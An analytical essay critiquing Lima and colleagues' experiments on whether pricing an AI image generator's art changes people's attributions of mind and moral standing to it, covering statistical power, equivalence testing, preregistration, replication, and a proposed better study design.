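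They chose a program that generates images, which nobody would call a social robot. The program has no face to respond to, so they treated its pictures as its "face" and counted viewing and pricing them as the encounter. They defend this by pointing out that art is a social practice. Curators, critics, dealers and buyers together decide what counts as art and what it is worth, so people who judge a program's pictures may be accepting the program as a participant in that practice.

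The pictures came from a pilot study. An image generator trained on more than 81,000 paintings produced 200 images, and one of the researchers, with extensive training in art, picked 58. Forty-five Americans on Prolific each saw 20 of these and guessed whether a human artist or an AI had made each one. The researchers told them that the set was mixed and revealed only at the end that a program had made every picture. They kept the ten pictures on which guesses were most evenly divided. If they had chosen pictures that looked like human work, later participants might not have believed that a machine made them. Each picture received only about 16 guesses, so some of the ten may be less ambiguous than they seemed, but this hardly matters for the rest of the study.

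### What the two studies found

For Study 1, Lima and colleagues recruited 160 people and kept 140 after removing those who failed an attention check or had evaluated AI art in an earlier study. Half rated the program's mind and then priced each picture between $0 and $10,000, while the other half did the same tasks in reverse order. If the encounter with its art changes how people see the program, the two groups should rate its mind differently.

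The ratings ran from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Six questions covered agency, six covered experience, and two more asked whether the program could create art and whether it could experience art.

| | Rated the mind first | Priced the pictures first | p | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 1.97 | 1.74 | 0.15 | −0.24 |
| Experience | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Can create art | 2.38 | 2.77 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
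| Can experience art | 0.88 | 1.29 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Average price | $2,149 | $3,244 | 0.001 | 0.55 |

Ratings of agency and experience did not differ significantly. The two questions about art came closer, but those differences disappeared when the researchers controlled for how highly each participant had priced the pictures. With four comparisons, one p-value of 0.04 isn't remarkable anyway.

The clearest difference was in the prices people gave the program's pictures, which were about a third lower among those who had just rated its mind. Lima and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, and suggest that thinking about the program's lack of a mind made its work seem less valuable.

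Study 2 was closer to Coeckelbergh's idea that a machine's standing depends on how people value it. The researchers recruited 315 people, kept 263 and divided them into four groups. After pricing each picture, participants saw a price attributed to other people and could change their own. One group rated the program before seeing any pictures, and then saw the median prices from Study 1. The other three groups priced the pictures before rating the program. One of them saw the same median prices, one saw prices a third as high, and one saw prices three times as high.

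Participants in Study 2 also rated the program's moral standing on six items: how far it has legitimate interests of its own, could hold rights, "has inherent value", is more than a tool, ought to be protected and should count morally. Lima and colleagues added these items because an experience scale alone would be a poor test of the relational view. Average moral standing was 1.17 out of 4, well above the average of 0.28 for experience. Neither rating differed significantly between the groups.

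One of the six items, "has inherent value", is doubtful because in the factor analysis it grouped with the ability to create art and not with the other five. Most participants had just spent several minutes pricing pictures, so they may have been thinking of what the pictures were worth. The researchers averaged all six items, but averaging only the other five would give a cleaner measure.

They also ran a manipulation check, a test of whether a treatment did what it was supposed to do, by measuring how much participants changed their prices after seeing other people's. Those who saw inflated prices raised their own. Everyone else lowered theirs, and the cuts did not differ significantly between people who had seen the median and people who had seen a third of it. So the inflated prices worked as intended, but there is little sign that the deflated prices had a different effect from the median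 prices.

People cut their prices after seeing the median. Lima and colleagues suspect that having to think more about AI art made participants value it less. But the average could also have fallen because a few very high prices moved towards the median. If five people price a picture at $100, $200, $500, $2,000 and $9,000, the median is $500 but the average is $2,360. If everyone then moves halfway towards the median, the average falls to $1,430, although nobody thinks less of AI art than before.

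The only significant difference in ratings was in agency. The group that rated the program before seeing any pictures averaged 1.86, and the group that saw inflated prices averaged 1.31 (p = 0.02, d = 0.55). Lima and colleagues take this to suggest that seeing others overvalue a machine's work lowers its perceived agency. But these two groups also did the tasks in a different order. The average across all participants was 1.45, so if the four groups were about the same size, the two that saw median or deflated prices must have averaged

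(4 × 1.45 − 1.86 − 1.31) / 2 ≈ 1.3.

All three groups that priced the pictures first therefore gave similar ratings, whatever prices they saw. The order of the tasks is a more likely cause than the prices, and in Study 1, participants who priced first also gave somewhat lower agency ratings.

The striking price difference from Study 1 did not replicate in Study 2. The group that rated the mind first and the group that priced first and saw median prices valued the pictures almost equally, at roughly $1,980 and $1,930. Lima and colleagues think that seeing other people's prices may have masked the effect. Perhaps it did, but they rely on that effect for their main theoretical conclusion, that relational and property-based approaches to standing may be intertwined. One exploratory result that did not replicate in the same paper is weak support for that conclusion. The result also concerns what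 pictures are worth, and a person can think a picture worthless without having any view on what we owe to whoever painted it.

### Whether the prediction follows from the claim

Suppose the null result on standing is accurate, and pricing a program's pictures doesn't change how people regard the program. This counts against the relational view only if that view predicted a change.

One reason to doubt that it did is that the encounter was so slight. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, the legal scholar Mamak quotes Gunkel as saying that status depends on how the other "supervenes before us" and how we decide to respond. In these studies, participants and the program never addressed each other, and nothing the participants did could affect it. Pricing is also a strange way to test a theory inspired by Levinas, since pricing something usually means treating it as a thing one might buy.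 People who feel close to a painter through the paintings have generally spent more than a few minutes with them, and often know something of the painter's life.

Study 2 is even further from its source. Coeckelbergh wrote about a user's own attachment to a robot, but the experiment measured strangers' opinions of pictures, in dollars. The manipulation check doesn't solve this problem, because it shows that some participants changed their prices, not that any of them became attached to the program.

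Lima and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that they don't aim to confirm or debunk either philosopher's approach, that their stimuli may not have simulated the social interactions the two philosophers have in mind, and that the results may not extend to social robots. They mention Darling's anecdotes about people who wanted to protect such robots after interacting with them.

Even with a better encounter, a theory about what grounds standing may not predict anything about ratings. If I promise to help you move house, I am bound to help, even if I report in a survey that I feel no more obliged than before. Similarly, a relationship might give a machine standing that the people in it fail to notice.

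Gunkel can't fully rely on this reply, because he says that moral consideration is "decided and conferred" in actual relationships, which makes people's responses part of what creates standing. But a null result still wouldn't refute him, just as a couple who never exchange vows wouldn't refute the view that couples become married by exchanging them. The result would suggest that these participants conferred nothing on this program, and he could agree that it therefore has no standing, at least as far as they are concerned.

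An experiment can test the psychological claim that accompanies the theory, that we respond to others first and find properties in them afterwards. If this claim is true, people who have had a real encounter with a machine should attribute more of a mind, or more standing, to it than people who haven't. Study 1's prediction follows from this claim if pricing ten pictures counts as a real encounter. This linking assumption is the one to reject, and anyone who rejects it has to set the result aside, whether or not it supports the prediction.

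In *Should Robots Have Standing?*, Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022) introduce the collection in which the study appeared. They write that the study's findings offer insights into "the operative limits of moral status attribution", but don't say what those limits are. They then say that "these three essays" support a form of relational ethics, although they have just discussed four, so it isn't clear whether they include this study. If they do, it is hard to see what result they would have counted against their view.

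Others have drawn the opposite conclusion just as quickly. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the conjoint experiment by Ladak and colleagues, in which people favoured AIs that express emotions, behave prosocially or have a body, and concludes that this "directly supports" a relational approach. But participants may have treated those features as signs that the machine can feel. They also favoured machines built for companionship, as Ladak and colleagues had predicted, but they may have assumed that these machines feel more. Wang and Krumhuber, whom Ladak and colleagues cite, found that people attribute more emotional experience to robots with a social purpose than to robots with an economic one. If favourable answers from the public directly supported the relational view, the unmoved participants who priced pictures would directly count against it. Both inferences need the linking assumptions,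 and also a bridge premise if the conclusion is about what standing really is.

### How much the null result rules out

In discussing Study 2, Lima and colleagues write that their results show that interacting with a program's output "should not influence" how people ascribe moral standing to it. This claim is stronger than their data allow, whether or not pricing is a social relation.

The difference in experience ratings in Study 1, 0.25 against 0.42, has a p-value of 0.13. If the order of the tasks made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 13% of such studies. This does not mean that there is a 13% or 87% chance that the order makes no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so this one isn't significant. The ratings did differ in the direction one would expect if the encounter made people see more of a mind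 in the program.

Whether a study can be expected to detect an effect depends on its power, which is the chance that it gives a significant result if there is a real effect of a certain size. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each for 80% power is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Lima and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people to detect a medium effect, equivalent to a d of about 0.5, and they ended up with 140. With about 70 people in each group, Study 1 had 80% power only for effects of about 0.47 or more.

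| True effect size d | Chance of a significant result with 70 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 393 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 175 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 63 |

If looking at the pictures had a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study of this size would miss it almost four times out of five. Study 2 had about 66 people per group and had to correct for six comparisons between pairs of groups, so it had 80% power only for differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

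Power is most useful before a study. Afterwards, a confidence interval says more, because it also takes into account what the researchers found. If one repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For an effect size with n people in each group, the interval is approximately

d ± 1.96 × √(2/n + d²/(4n)).

With d = 0.25 and two groups of 70, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.58. On the rating scale, that means ratings from about 0.05 points lower to 0.39 points higher after pricing the pictures. The data are compatible with no effect, and also with an effect larger than the medium one that Lima and colleagues designed the study to find. It would be wrong to report them as evidence that the encounter makes no difference.

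To show that an effect is absent, or too small to matter, a researcher needs an equivalence test. She first decides on the smallest effect she would care about, say 0.2 in either direction. She then tests whether the true effect is below 0.2 and whether it is above −0.2, and claims equivalence only if both tests succeed. In practice this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. In Study 1 it runs from about −0.03 to 0.53, so the test fails by a wide margin. For an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, she would need about

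n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.2² ≈ 428

people in each group, about six times as many as in Study 1.

The standing scale in Study 2 doesn't help much. If two of the groups had the same average, with about 66 people in each and a standard deviation of 0.90, the 95% interval for the difference between them would run from about −0.3 to 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

The experience ratings also show a floor effect, which more participants would not fix. When answers crowd at the bottom of a scale, they have little room to fall, and real changes in opinion may not show up. In Study 1, experience averaged 0.34 out of 4, so at most about a third of participants can have averaged 1 or more. Someone who goes from certain to only fairly sure that the program feels nothing may tick 0 both times. A small average change can also hide a large change in a few people. If one participant in ten moved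 from 0 to 1.3, the average would rise by only 0.13, an effect size of about 0.2.

Making the machine more expressive may not move answers up from the bottom of the scale. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants remained unconvinced that a robot could feel much pain even when it could detect and simulate emotions. Still, they sometimes attributed more mind to the robot when it was harmed on purpose, so some effects can be detected even when ratings are low.

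With averages this low, a few careless participants can noticeably raise a group's score too. The group that priced ten pictures before the mind questions had more time to get bored. If seven more people clicked at random in this group of 70 than in the other, that alone would raise its average by about 0.17 points, which is the whole observed difference.

### Preregistration and the replication record

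There are several reasonable ways to analyse Study 1. For example, an analyst could take prices into account or ignore them, and that choice determines whether the encounter appears to change how people see the program's artistic abilities.

A researcher who preregisters a study settles such choices before collecting data, by posting a dated public record of her hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules, main measure and analysis. Sytsma and colleagues describe preregistration as part of a wider move towards open science, which also involves publishing raw data and analysis code. Lima and colleagues did publish their data and scripts, so a sceptic can drop the "inherent value" item and see whether the results change.

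If the researcher wants to show that an effect is absent, the plan should also state the smallest effect that matters. She may still run other analyses if she labels them exploratory. But preregistration doesn't fix a weak linking assumption. Registering every detail of Lima and colleagues' Study 1 would not have made pricing pictures any more of a social relation.

Open science became popular partly because so many published findings failed to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large. The 97% figure was already suspiciously high, because even if every hypothesis had been true and every study had 80% power, only about 80% would have produced significant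 results. Presumably many null results went unpublished. More recent replications of 164 papers across the social and behavioural sciences succeeded about half the time.

Experimental philosophy has done better. Pölzler reports that the XPhi Replicability Project repeated 40 studies from the field and about 70% replicated. The replication teams judged 31 of the 40 replications successful. On the strictest of the project's three criteria, which compares effect sizes, 24 of 34 passed.

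This record is encouraging, but we can't use it to judge how far to trust a result like that of Lima and colleagues. Pölzler points out that only three of the 40 studies had reported null effects. Careless answers usually weaken effects, so they are most likely to have distorted null results, which the project hardly tested.

The project also found "radically different rates of replicability" for different types of study, according to Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*. In content-based studies, researchers change something in the case itself, such as whether a robot feels pain. In context-based studies, everyone answers the same question and researchers change something else in the situation. The project offers the field's preference for content-based studies as one explanation for its good replication record. Lima and colleagues changed the order of the tasks and the prices that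 other people had supposedly given, so their studies are context-based and the 70% figure probably overstates their chance of replicating.

Replications can be wrong too. The project couldn't reproduce a finding by Grau and Pury that people's views about love are related to their views about reference (what names refer to). Machery, Grau and Pury (2020), in *Love and Power*, argue that the replication probably failed because it had too little statistical power. Grau and Pury are defending their own result, but the problem is common. Suppose a team assumes the published effect of 0.5 is accurate and recruits 104 people per group, which would give 95% power. If the true effect is 0.3, the power is only 58%, and the team will miss it about two times in five.

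A successful replication may only repeat the original study's mistake. If participants refuse to believe that a metal box feels pain, a second study will meet the same refusal and reproduce the misleading result.

### A better test

A better test of the relational claim would give people more time with a machine that responds to them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) come much closer to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their preregistered trial, 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal, then randomly assigned participants to the versions.

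After a month, people who had talked with the warm versions scored about five points higher out of 100 on questions about whether AI really is conscious and can feel emotions, pleasure and pain. They also felt sadder when conversations ended. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered the same questions about consciousness a month later. The warm and cold groups in that trial differed by less than one point, which was not significant.

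This suggests that a single session with ten pictures was too little to test the relational claim. Comparisons between the two trials are weaker than those within them, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a trial, and any immediate effect of the single conversation had a month to fade. The result is also difficult to cite in support of Gunkel, because the warm chatbots simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experiences. Participants who came to believe in AI consciousness may have believed what the chatbot said, which is a response to evidence about its properties. They could also believe that AI is conscious without thinking that one can wrong it.

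A researcher could separate the relationship from the evidence by adding people who see the same conversations without taking part in them. Suppose she has three groups:

- Talkers chat with a warm chatbot every weekday for four weeks.
- Readers each read one talker's conversations at the same pace.
- A comparison group chats for four weeks with a formal but equally helpful chatbot.

In every group, the chatbot neither claims nor denies having feelings. Readers see the same signs of a mind as their talker did, but the chatbot never addresses them. If people grant standing because of what a machine seems able to feel, talkers and readers should grant about the same amount, but if taking part in a relationship matters in itself, talkers should grant more. The comparison group would show whether any effect comes from warmth or just from regular contact. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately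 warm chatbots produced more attachment than very warm ones, so she should use a moderately warm one.

The design has two weaknesses. Talkers have to agree to let a stranger read what they write, which may keep the conversations from becoming personal. Readers may also get bored and drop out, and if many more readers than talkers leave, the groups will no longer be comparable.

Her main measure could be how strongly participants agree, from 0 to 100, that someone could wrong this chatbot itself. This scale can register smaller differences among low ratings than a five-point scale can. She would also ask what they think the chatbot can feel and how attached they are to it. The attachment question is her manipulation check, and it fits Coeckelbergh's condition much better than prices do. Everyone would answer the same questions in the same order before and after the four weeks.

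To show that an effect is smaller than 0.2, she needs about 428 people per group at the end. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants finished, so she should recruit about 481 per group, or 1,443 in all. If answers from before the four weeks correlate at 0.6 with the final ones, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 36% of the variance, and about 274 people per group at the end would be enough.

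She can then write down in advance what she will conclude from each result. The intervals below are 90% confidence intervals for the difference in standing between talkers and readers, in standard deviations.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Talkers are no more attached to the chatbot than readers | The relationship didn't form, so the study doesn't test the claim |
| Interval entirely above 0.2, and an equivalence test shows no difference in what people think it can feel | Taking part raises the standing people grant without changing their view of its mind, which supports the relational account of moral psychology |
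| Interval entirely above 0.2, and talkers also think it can feel more | Taking part changes both, but the study can't show which change came first |
| Interval entirely between −0.2 and 0.2 | Taking part adds little to seeing the same behaviour, which counts against the relational account for chatbots like this one |
| Interval entirely below −0.2 | Taking part lowers the standing people grant, which counts against the account more strongly |
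| Interval includes 0.2 or −0.2 | The study hasn't settled whether there is an effect large enough to matter |

If the interval falls between −0.2 and 0.2, a defender of the relational view could still say that a month of scheduled, paid conversations isn't a real relationship. That might be a fair objection, but it would be more convincing if he made it before seeing the data. The researcher should therefore show him the design before collecting data and ask what kind of encounter he would accept as a test.
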